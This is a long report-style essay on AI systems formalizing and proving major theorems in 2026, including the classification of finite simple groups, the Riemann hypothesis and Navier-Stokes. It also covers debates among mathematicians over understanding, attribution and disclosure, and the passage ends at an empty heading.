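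### Errors in the enormous theorem

The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, by contrast, was never easy to survey. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built, somewhat as whole numbers are built from primes. The theorem says that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages. They announced it complete in 1983, but a gap remained until 2004, when two of them filled it with 1,221 more pages.

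In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a complete formal version, described in its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). One core contributor was Bhavik Mehta, who had supervised Hariharan's master's thesis on sphere packing. The check exposed errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments. A Chinese news article, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), counts 34 major logical discrepancies.

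The most interesting error was in John Walter's 1986 proof of the unbalanced group theorem, one of the many results the classification depends on. According to 虎嗅网, an important claim in the proof is false for PSL₂(49), a group with 58,800 elements. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they took a different route and explained the problem in an accompanying paper. The repair needed a new theorem, which the team proved with the classification specialists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on work Solomon had published in 1976.

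In this case, checking gave specialists a counterexample, a new theorem and a paper about both that they can read, and the classification still stands. But the benefit is local. Nobody is going to read 43 million lines to find out why the classification has 26 exceptions, and the old proof is no shorter.

A group based at Tsinghua University in Beijing had been working towards the same goal. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the group used AI to formalize four of the supporting theorems between January and August 2026, and resolved a conflict between the definitions in two standard sources. An earlier formalization of one of the four took 15 people six years. A member of the team said in September that a full check was still very far off, but Axiom announced one the next month. The Tsinghua work may still be valuable, but it can no longer lead to the first complete check.

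### Famous theorems are unusual

These examples cannot show what computer checking does to ordinary mathematics. Companies chose theorems that impress investors and the public, and reported the attempts that worked. Most of those theorems already had devoted experts and plenty of explanation. A routine paper with few readers may have neither, so a formal proof could more easily become the only version anyone consults.

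The contrast between the older projects and the company ones is also hard to interpret, because they differed in pace and purpose as well as in their use of AI. Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment were slow and run by people who wanted to learn, while Gauss was fast and run by a company that wanted a test. A company that wanted to teach people could use the same AI system more slowly, and a human team racing for priority could write ugly code by hand.

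In *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), mathematicians describe using AI to build a library for their own field. They formalized their papers only to check that the results were correct, but took more care over the library because they wanted others to reuse and trust it. They deliberately worked on it at a pace that let them understand the code, and say they gained fundamentally new insights into how their field fits together. That is their own judgment, but it resembles Scholze's experience and suggests that using AI need not prevent such insights.

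### Competing to be useful

In *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023), Avigad had already argued that formal libraries are a better measure of progress than the famous theorems people prove with them. Companies have begun to advertise libraries too. Nine days after the classification, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* (2026), a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. It has about 16 million lines, and the company calls it the largest reusable library of formal mathematics ever built. Other projects can import its theorems, and each formal statement links to the original passage, which mathematicians already know.

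AI systems can tidy many papers together as well as a single proof. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes agents that formalize a batch of papers and merge definitions that several of them share into one general version. For example, two papers on optimization had each defined the same way of enlarging an object by a small amount ε, and the agents proposed a single definition for both. The agents favour definitions that recur often, so they would pick out the lemma about 6 if enough papers needed it, but they would miss a concept that only one paper has used so far, even if it later turned out to matter.

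People can also build a library for reuse from the start. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs eight infinite families of simple groups and 15 of the 26 exceptions, and keeps the geometric objects they act on. Axiom's theorem guarantees that the list of groups is complete. Höhn's library lets a mathematician pick a group and work with it.

Such libraries are more likely to earn as much credit as a first check if people use them. Use is easier to measure than understanding because Lean projects record what they import. A year from now, it should be possible to count how many outside projects rely on the Stacks library, on Höhn's groups and on the sphere-packing code.

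## New theorems proved by AI, and who understood them

When Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians had been writing books and giving lectures about its proof for thirty years. When an AI system is the first to prove a theorem, nobody has lectured on the proof, and possibly nobody understands it well enough to. By December 2026, AI systems had proved enough new theorems to compare how long each proof was, who had followed it, what people disclosed about how it was found, and what mathematicians did with it next. Experts understood some of the proofs within weeks, but nobody has read the longest one from beginning to end.

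### Proofs short enough to read

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The four corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Two equilateral triangles with unit sides that share a side also have four corners, but they give five such pairs.

For large n, a square grid of n points with the right spacing has many pairs at distance 1. In the grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7² and the coordinates can be swapped or change sign. Shrinking the grid so that √65 becomes 1 gives nearly every point 16 others at distance 1. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more such points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, specifically that for some constant C the number of pairs at distance 1 never exceeds n^(1 +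 C/log log n).

The grid comes from the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole and i² = −1. OpenAI's published disproof instead uses number systems of higher and higher degree, so each number needs more and more whole-number coordinates. Mathematicians then wrote a companion paper about the disproof. A reader's comment on vzocca's newsletter quotes one of them, Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Tsimerman could therefore see how the new idea differed from the attempt he had given up. The same commenter complains that OpenAI's proof doesn't list its authors or contributors, which makes it harder to tell how much people helped.

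Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who was involved in several of these cases, has a one-page disproof of the unit-distance conjecture as Erdős stated it. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes that disproof in Lean.

On October 5 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams posted *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions in computer science. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. A program can solve it in about n² steps by sorting the list and then, for each number, searching for the other two from both ends inwards. APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of n places, and the usual method takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower either exponent, and had shown that if this was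 true, many other problems must also be slow to solve. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

No user will notice the difference. Ignoring constant factors, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n² for a million numbers, and n would need more than 370 digits for the saving to reach half. The result matters because it shows that the assumptions were false, and because of whatever idea made the saving possible. An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams said that the two authors had simplified and strengthened it. People can rarely strengthen an argument they do not follow, so this is good evidence that the two understood the proof.

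According to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, if a low-degree polynomial in many yes-or-no inputs stays between 0 and 1 but varies noticeably, at least one input must have a noticeable influence on its value. The probability that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with a degree at most twice the number of times the computer reads its input. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can predict the quantum computer's answer in most cases by repeatedly reading the most influential remaining input. A quantum computer therefore cannot need exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer on most random inputs.

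The start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November, with a system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof has a Lean certificate. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

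On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator maps vectors to vectors, preserving addition and scaling. For example, the operator that sends (x, y) to (2x + y, 3y) keeps every point of the horizontal axis on that axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a complex space of finite dimension two or more, every operator has an invariant subspace other than the zero vector alone and the whole space. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether the same is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space for operators that never stretch a vector by more than a fixed factor. The paper constructs an operator of this kind whose only closed invariant subspaces are the zero vector alone and the whole space.

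According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checkers. Specialists can read the five-page argument in an afternoon, but they may need much longer to see how anyone could have thought of the construction.

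### Correct, but hard to learn from

In July Alpöge and Claude settled the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Fortune (2026) that one can check that the answer is correct, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

A month later Alpöge announced that the six-sphere, the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in seven-dimensional space, has a complex structure. A complex structure lets mathematicians use complex numbers as coordinates on small patches of the sphere, consistently where the patches overlap. The paper, written with Claude, is nearly 100 pages long, which is not unusual in geometry. But Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Quanta Magazine it was "so poorly written". The main complaint was about the exposition, which a good editor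 or a better model could fix, not any special difficulty in the mathematics.

### Navier-Stokes, on paper and by telephone

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force. The term (u · ∇)u can concentrate motion in a small region, while ν∆u smooths it out. One of the Millennium problems is, roughly, to determine whether this smoothing always keeps the fluid's speed finite. On September 8 OpenAI announced a proof that it does not. According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the speed becomes infinite in a finite time when an outside force pushes the fluid. The written proof has 166 pages and the Lean version has 616,000 lines, or about 3,700 lines per page.

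Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted about related work he did with Alpöge. According to the blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the work built on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, and Buckmaster also described his interactions with OpenAI. Buckmaster could explain the work to Terence Tao in a half-hour phone call.

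Computer checking does not explain why one project was so easy to convey, because Lean played a major role in both. Buckmaster knew the subject and could leave out whatever Tao already knew, and Tao could interrupt. Specialists were probably familiar with some of the ideas from the earlier program. However, half an hour is long enough to explain a strategy but not to verify hundreds of estimates. OpenAI's 166 pages might also have become much clearer after half an hour with someone who had mastered them.

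### Too many manuscripts to read

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew three of them because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt. This disclosure is useful because it shows that the model made progress on only about 9% of the problems.

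It also means that, for many of the manuscripts, no one may ever have known the argument. A mathematician who spends months guiding an AI system learns something, even if the system finds the last steps, while someone who types one prompt may learn nothing. The Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of papers came with checkable code. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all of that code and checking that it was consistent, "not that I understood any of them".

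A person who read one manuscript every working day would need almost three years to read them all. Calegari has already found good ideas in them. Other readers will presumably start with manuscripts on problems they already care about, and the rest may go unread for a long time.

### Seventeen million lines

In August, Anthropic published a result about the Riemann zeta function. It had asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but Claude obtained a partial result instead. Claude wrote this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Anthropic reports that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined the work to see how it related to earlier results, while another employee and Claude produced a Lean version.

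The formal proof of the full hypothesis, by contrast, came out before any explanation. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that on November 20 Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with a four-page note. The code also proves a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions. The note announces the proof but does not contain it. Alpöge said he left it out because he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument and thought it inappropriate to post an enormous document that nobody could read. He said he intended to understand the argument and then write it up properly.

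In the note, Alpöge also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he called this a joke. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he had made the text as long as possible because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and the real length was about 60,000 pages. That is still four times the length of the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The joke did some harm because news reports repeated the larger number as a measure of how incomprehensible the proof was.

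Alpöge disclosed more about how the proof was found than about what it contains. In his note, he gives a rough timeline and says he guided the work towards the right setting before Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. According to a Quanta report cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge guided the work for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from single prompts.

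### One day to certify it

Kit Yates, a mathematician who discussed the proof on BBC radio, notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that mathematicians usually take months to check a major proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026), in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, certified this one the next day. They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

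- The formal statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers accepted it.

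Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that the usual set theory is sound. This answers much of DeMillo and Lipton's question about who checks the checker. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes on the day of its release.

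None of this required anyone to understand the argument. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The communities ended their statement by saying they looked forward to work that would explain the new ideas.

### What people could explain two weeks later

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann guessed that all its zeros, apart from some trivial ones, have real part 1/2. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the distribution of the primes. If the zero's real part is β, the wave's height at x grows roughly like x^β. So if Riemann's hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to x is within roughly √x of the expected number.

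Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into three parts:

1. Arithmetic gives an upper limit, barely larger than √x, for certain weighted sums over primes. The limit holds on stretches of the number line from Y to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as you like.
2. A zero with real part above 1/2 would produce waves that break this limit. With β = 0.6, for instance, the wave at x = 10²⁰ would have a height of about 10¹², while √x is only 10¹⁰. So there is no such zero.
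3. Zeros come in mirror-image pairs on either side of 1/2. A zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner at 0.6, so there are none below 1/2 either.

Number theorists know the methods in parts 2 and 3 well. The difficulty is in part 1, which uses chains of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. The chains have about √x links, or about 1,000 when x = 1,000,000.

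People began to explain the proof almost immediately. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on November 21 and a 265-page version the next day, written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. Rubinstein (2026) explains in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the guide deduces the hypothesis from a main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so it does not prove the inequality.

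On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a compact Lean version that proves exactly the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half of one percent of the original. Rubinstein's checks confirmed it the next day. *Pruned or Rewritten* (2026), a comparison of three versions of the code, quotes a notice that calls the short proof "a rewriting" of Alpöge's, so the shortening involved more than deleting unused lines. Sernau's team also made an edition for people to read, which is about four times longer than the compact one, so the shortest proof a kernel will accept is evidently not the easiest to follow.

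Rubinstein then wrote a 45-page outline of the shortened proof, according to McBurnett. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account that lists the steps it assumes without proof. On December 2 the mathematician Olga Holtz posted a short derivation in classical style, following Sernau and Rubinstein. But Holtz (2026) states in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* that the paper does not derive the essential arithmetic bound.

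Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's paper explain how the hypothesis follows from an arithmetic estimate, and leave the proof of the estimate to Lean. First Proof's referees complained about a similar imbalance, but these accounts are much more useful because they identify what is missing, so other people know where to start.

Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, an outside expert, talk about the proof eleven days after its release. Someone can lecture on a proof while still taking its hardest estimate on trust, so the lecture is better evidence of interest than of full understanding.

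Within ten days, the company Axiom had also extended the method to a version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems, although its result depends on three published theorems that have not been formalized. Extending a method is a good sign of understanding when a mathematician does it unaided, but an AI company might extend one without anyone understanding much more than before.

### A proof people could read

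On the day of Alpöge's release, mathematicians also received a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis without using AI. Ravi Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that the Stanford mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying the draft closely for months and that it looked good so far. The plan had been for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the writing.

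Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems. About ninety people and their coding agents then formalized the draft in Lean, and McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many such errors may be easy to repair, but the group also showed that the whole argument is circular because it rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

An expert had followed the draft for months without settling whether it worked. Readability is still valuable, since readers needed a written argument to find the faulty step. But the case counts against treating an unread, certified proof as worse than a readable draft on every measure, because the Lean archive contained a proof of the theorem and the draft still did not.

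### The cases side by side

| Result | Form and size | How people found it | Who worked through it, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance disproof | A proof from OpenAI; Alpöge's disproof of Erdős's exact form takes one page | OpenAI's proof lists no contributors, according to a commenter | Mathematicians wrote a companion paper |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | A research paper | An unreleased Anthropic model produced the proof | Its two human authors simplified and strengthened it |
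| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | A proof with a Lean certificate | A start-up's system found it on the third day of a run | Experts went through it and understood it |
| Invariant subspace problem | 5 pages, with a formal version | An internal Anthropic model found the counterexample | Anthropic's researchers confirmed it |
| Six-sphere | Nearly 100 pages | Alpöge worked with Claude | Abouzaid found the paper badly written |
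| Navier-Stokes | 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean | OpenAI announced it hours after Buckmaster's post | Buckmaster explained related work to Tao in half an hour |
| October release | 722 manuscripts, about 45% with checkable code | An unreleased model, mostly after a single prompt | OpenAI withdrew three; Calegari saw "tremendous ideas" in the papers |
| Riemann hypothesis | 17 million lines of Lean, rewritten in 76,000 | Alpöge guided Claude for months | Several partial guides within two weeks, but no full written proof |

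Length explains part of the pattern, since people absorbed the shortest proofs first. But the six-sphere paper is shorter than many papers that specialists read without complaint. It seems to matter at least as much whether somebody already understands the argument when it comes out. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did, and so did Buckmaster, but Alpöge said that he did not yet.

It also helps if the idea is close to something specialists have already considered, as it was for Tsimerman. The Riemann proof is harder because few people know all the mathematics it uses. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Zador compared five Lean proofs by sorting their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29%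 of the links between steps joined different fields. Zador is not a mathematician and used a program to sort the steps by the names of files and results, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that explaining the proof will take a team.

Two weeks is also very short. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, in three papers totaling fewer than 70 pages, and experts did not finish publishing full accounts until 2006. Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to distill the ideas of the Riemann proof. If they take three years, that will be no longer than it took for Perelman's. It would be more worrying if specialists were still taking the arithmetic estimate on trust in 2030 because nobody saw a reason to work it out.

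### Why famous theorems may mislead

The Riemann hypothesis is the theorem mathematicians are least likely to leave unexplained. Hundreds of people filled a lecture theatre to hear about it, and several started writing guides within days. McBurnett sees this as a sign that status is shifting towards explaining and checking. It shows that people want to explain a famous theorem, but nobody yet knows whether explaining it will help any of them get a job. An obscure manuscript from the October release could be just as hard to follow and attract no readers.

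The number of guides is also a poor measure of how many people understand the proof, because AI systems drafted much of the text in Rubinstein's first guide and Adriazola's account. A person can direct such a draft and learn a great deal from it, yet still be unable to defend every page. Someone who produces a guide without studying it carefully might learn much less.

These results are also less independent than they look. Alpöge worked on the six-sphere, the Jacobian conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and the project with Buckmaster, and Anthropic's models produced most of the other proofs in the table. One person's habits and one company's choices about what to publish therefore account for much of the pattern. Most of the quickly absorbed results, though not the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, were counterexamples or faster methods, which can be shorter than a proof that something holds in every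 case.

OpenAI's October release would make a fairer sample, because it includes many problems that are not famous. Researchers could pick 50 of the manuscripts at random and look a year later for talks, corrected versions, simpler proofs and papers that use their methods. They could do the same for 50 papers written by people on similar problems, since many of those go unread too.

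## What mathematicians said and what institutions changed

While specialists worked through the new proofs, thousands of mathematicians signed public statements about AI's effect on mathematics. The two with the most signatures defend the importance of understanding. The clearest change in practice so far is that more authors disclose their use of AI. Disclosure helps readers see how someone found a theorem, but it doesn't help them understand why the theorem is true.

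### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 people from 10 countries met in Leiden, in the Netherlands, to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. They included mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians. A working group of 16 then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which it published on June 2. One member, the anthropologist Rodrigo Ochigame, told Scientific American that he had probably never seen so much debate over such a short text. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration.

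The group began with the values it thinks mathematicians share. Proofs should make their conclusions certain and help people understand why they are true. Nobody should need secret knowledge or private equipment to follow an argument, and each result should have authors who answer for it. The group fears that technology companies will steer research towards problems that suit machines, and that mathematicians may permanently lose some of their broader understanding of the field.

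It made 23 recommendations, 11 of them for individual mathematicians, eight for mathematical organizations and funders, and four for policymakers. These bear most directly on understanding, attribution and disclosure:

| Aim | Recommendation | For whom |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Consider requiring people to describe the central arguments that automated tools find | Organizations |
| Understanding | Explain AI-assisted results in public, especially those in your own subfield | Individuals |
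| Attribution | Look for the sources that made a result possible, and say in the paper if you cannot credit them properly | Individuals |
| Attribution | Give credit and responsibility to people, not to automated systems | Individuals |
| Disclosure | Include a section in each paper on the tools and computing resources used | Individuals |

The first recommendation in the table would do the most for understanding, but the group offered it only as one of several measures that organizations might adopt. The group asked for disclosure much more firmly. A journal could therefore follow most of the advice and still publish a proof that hardly anyone can explain.

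Companies have already departed from some of the Leiden group's recommendations. The group wanted only people to receive credit, but in December Anthropic posted its paper on invariant subspaces under Claude's name. The group also wanted results to appear in refereed venues, with press releases and blog posts to supplement them, but OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once. Calegari complained that the manuscripts violated mathematicians' expectations about attribution. The group had acknowledged that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions.

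### The medallists' letter

OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof on September 8. Three days later, 25 Fields medallists published a letter, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The letter came out of a week of discussions among the medallists, and Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult other mathematicians as widely as the Leiden group had.

In their letter, the medallists take up Tao's August argument about proxies. They write that famous problems used to be landmarks, but that solving them was "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

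The medallists also note that supervisors often suggest a problem to a student mainly to develop the student's skills. A machine that solves the problem first may take away that training while adding little to mathematics. They also argue that ideas from AI need willing mathematicians to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject, so even a brilliant idea could go unused if young people leave mathematics.

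The letter calls a solution "a certain sign of new insights", which overstates how reliable that sign used to be. Critics of the 1976 four-color proof, for example, complained that it gave them too little insight. The letter's argument works just as well if a solution was usually a good sign of insight and is now a weaker one.

By September 16 the letter had more than 7,200 signatories, according to Doğan's reply on Proofs and Prompts. Tao's name drew particular attention because he had long been optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only months earlier. The medallists called for urgent action by mathematicians, companies and society, but proposed no specific rule or reward.

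### Solving problems for their own sake

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. Gowers (2026) begins *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* with his attempt, at about the age of 11, to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He started with cubes and wrote down the differences between neighboring ones, hoping to see why none of those differences was itself a cube. Then he took differences of the differences:

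```
1     8     27    64    125
   7     19    37    61
      12    18    24
          6     6
```

For cubes, the third row of differences is always 6, which is 3 × 2 × 1. Gowers noticed that for fourth powers the fourth row is always 24, which is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and that the pattern continues for higher powers. This did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but when teachers later introduced difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had discovered them himself. He therefore agrees with the medallists that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail to solve it.

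Gowers disagrees about the goal. In "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", an essay he wrote about 25 years earlier, he had described a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value conceptual understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He thinks it has been good for mathematics to have people all along the spectrum. He worried that many of them, himself included, would take the letter to mean that their temperament was somehow wrong.

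This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone who is enthusiastic about results has abandoned the subject's values. Some mathematicians have always put answers first. But AI threatens the way they have worked with mathematicians who care most about understanding. If someone who cares only about an answer can get it from a machine, those who want understanding lose a source of ideas. The problem-solvers may also lose the activity they enjoyed most.

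Gowers agrees that mathematics is in crisis, and suspects that most signatories worry less about what each individual understands than about what mathematicians understand collectively. He disclosed that OpenAI has given him early access to some models and free use of its professional versions, but has never paid him. His group in Cambridge had studied how people prove theorems in the hope of teaching computers to do it, and the success of language models removed one of the group's main motivations.

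### Whether understanding is a luxury

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". In his reply on Proofs and Prompts, he accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he says that ideas about understanding, and about what makes a proof valid, have changed repeatedly. Mathematicians moved from geometric constructions to symbolic calculation, then to numerical algorithms and computer-assisted proofs. They also accepted the classification of finite simple groups, despite its length.

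He also argues that mathematicians are selective about what they understand. They routinely use theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood, so a verified machine proof gives them one more tool. He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", since people live with many natural phenomena they do not fully understand, and a truth can be useful before anyone can explain it.

The history is good evidence against a single timeless standard of proof, but it is less reassuring about proofs that nobody has understood. When a mathematician used part of the classification without reading it, specialists had usually worked through that part and could answer questions. Nobody can do that yet for a file that no one understands. Nguyen's argument is strongest for someone using a theorem, who may need only to know that it is true, while someone trying to invent the next theory may need more.

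Benjamin Antieau also defends practical uses, though he prefers slow mathematics himself. In *Fast math/slow math* (Antieau, 2026), he lists reading one paper over several months among his favorite activities and compares this preference to the slow food movement. But universities employ mathematicians partly because they train engineers and scientists and help society solve technical problems. He argues that mathematicians cannot expect to keep their place in society if they refuse tools that could help. A mathematician could therefore personally value understanding most and still owe the public some fast results.

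### Goals that mathematicians never agreed on

Daniel Litt doubts that mathematicians have a common goal to defend. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he writes that some want to solve problems, some treat mathematics as play or poetry, and some want to pass on their love of it. They have mostly pursued these goals by proving theorems.

Litt imagines a computer, or a monkey, that starts from the standard axioms and applies the rules of deduction over and over without regard to meaning. It would prove theorems forever. It could also settle "open problems" if it first conjectured every possible statement in alphabetical order. Few people would think it had done a mathematician's job, so proving theorems and solving open problems cannot be the whole goal of mathematics.

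Litt then supposes that the monkey is clever enough to choose interesting questions, answer the most important ones and explain the answers beautifully. He thinks people would still be needed, because a beautiful explanation does not by itself make anyone understand. He expects an explosion of mathematics that will need more mathematicians than ever, provided people value human understanding.

Litt therefore rejects the popular idea that universities should reward exposition and theory-building, skills at which AI systems are arguably still worse than they are at proving theorems. He argues that AI improves much faster than universities adapt, so by the time a department had learned to hire good explainers, machines might explain better. This warning applies to Sanderson's proposal to reward motivated explanations if the goal is to protect jobs. The proposal can still help more people understand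 mathematics, because someone who learns a theorem well enough to explain it has gained understanding even if a machine explains it better.

Litt also worries about what happens if nothing changes. In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk he gave at OpenAI in August, Litt (2026) described a scenario in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better at mathematics than people are. He did not offer it as a prediction. In September he blamed the danger on how mathematical institutions are designed, and said mathematicians need a plan that works however AI companies behave.

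In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Karthik C. S., Sahai and Xue (2026) trace the difficulty to mathematicians themselves. They suggest that people who cannot separate the worth of their work from producing results and showing ability may have misunderstood the work. This may comfort a professor with a permanent post, but a student looking for a job cannot so easily ignore results, because hiring committees judge those results whatever the student believes.

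### How the companies responded

OpenAI had invited mathematicians to discuss these questions before the letter appeared. Sébastien Bubeck asked Litt to speak at the company's August summit about a future in which people lose their place in mathematics. But OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts 25 days after the medallists objected to mass production.

The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) called this total disregard for the norms of research. Concerned mathematicians had launched the association in September. The statement says that an advisory group on mathematics and AI, which OpenAI had cited to justify its work, had asked companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on their internal models at all. The association is a party to the dispute, but given the sequence of events, it is hard to believe that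 OpenAI took the medallists' main complaint seriously.

Anthropic's conduct was more mixed. Its staff made a readable edition of the shortened Riemann proof, but only after Alpöge had released the original without an explanation. Nguyen, who works at a third company, Google, wrote an essay in reply, though it may not reflect Google's policy.

### What a signature measures

The Leiden Declaration's website listed 2,616 signatories at one point and later 4,440 on its *Signatories* page. These counts show that concern is widespread, but they can't be used to work out what percentage of mathematicians share it, because those who disagreed or did not care are not on the list. Signing takes a minute and does not commit anyone to refereeing a paper or hiring an expositor.

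People also sign for different reasons. The medallists discussed plagiarism, the training of students and the future of other creative professions, and a signatory might care about only one of these. One person who signed the Leiden Declaration quoted a line from the medallists' letter, about problems being a tool and proxy, as if it came from the declaration. The signature shows that this person was worried, but not which recommendations they had read or meant to follow.

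Some signatories describe their own conduct. Peter Scholze, who signed the medallists' letter and praised the Leiden Declaration, says in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that he thinks about his mathematical ideas without AI and generally avoids reading AI-generated text. This is a stronger commitment than a signature, but other people cannot easily check whether he keeps it. His example also does not settle whether a mathematician who uses AI heavily will understand less.

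Statements can matter later even if they change little at first. Michael Barany, a historian in the Leiden working group, told the University of Edinburgh that mathematicians' conversations about values and institutions can affect their field as much as conversations about theories. Researchers could test this for the declaration by comparing signatories' papers before and after signing with those of similar mathematicians who did not sign. This should be possible because many entries on the list of signatories include an ORCID, an identifier that links people to their publications.

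### What authors disclose

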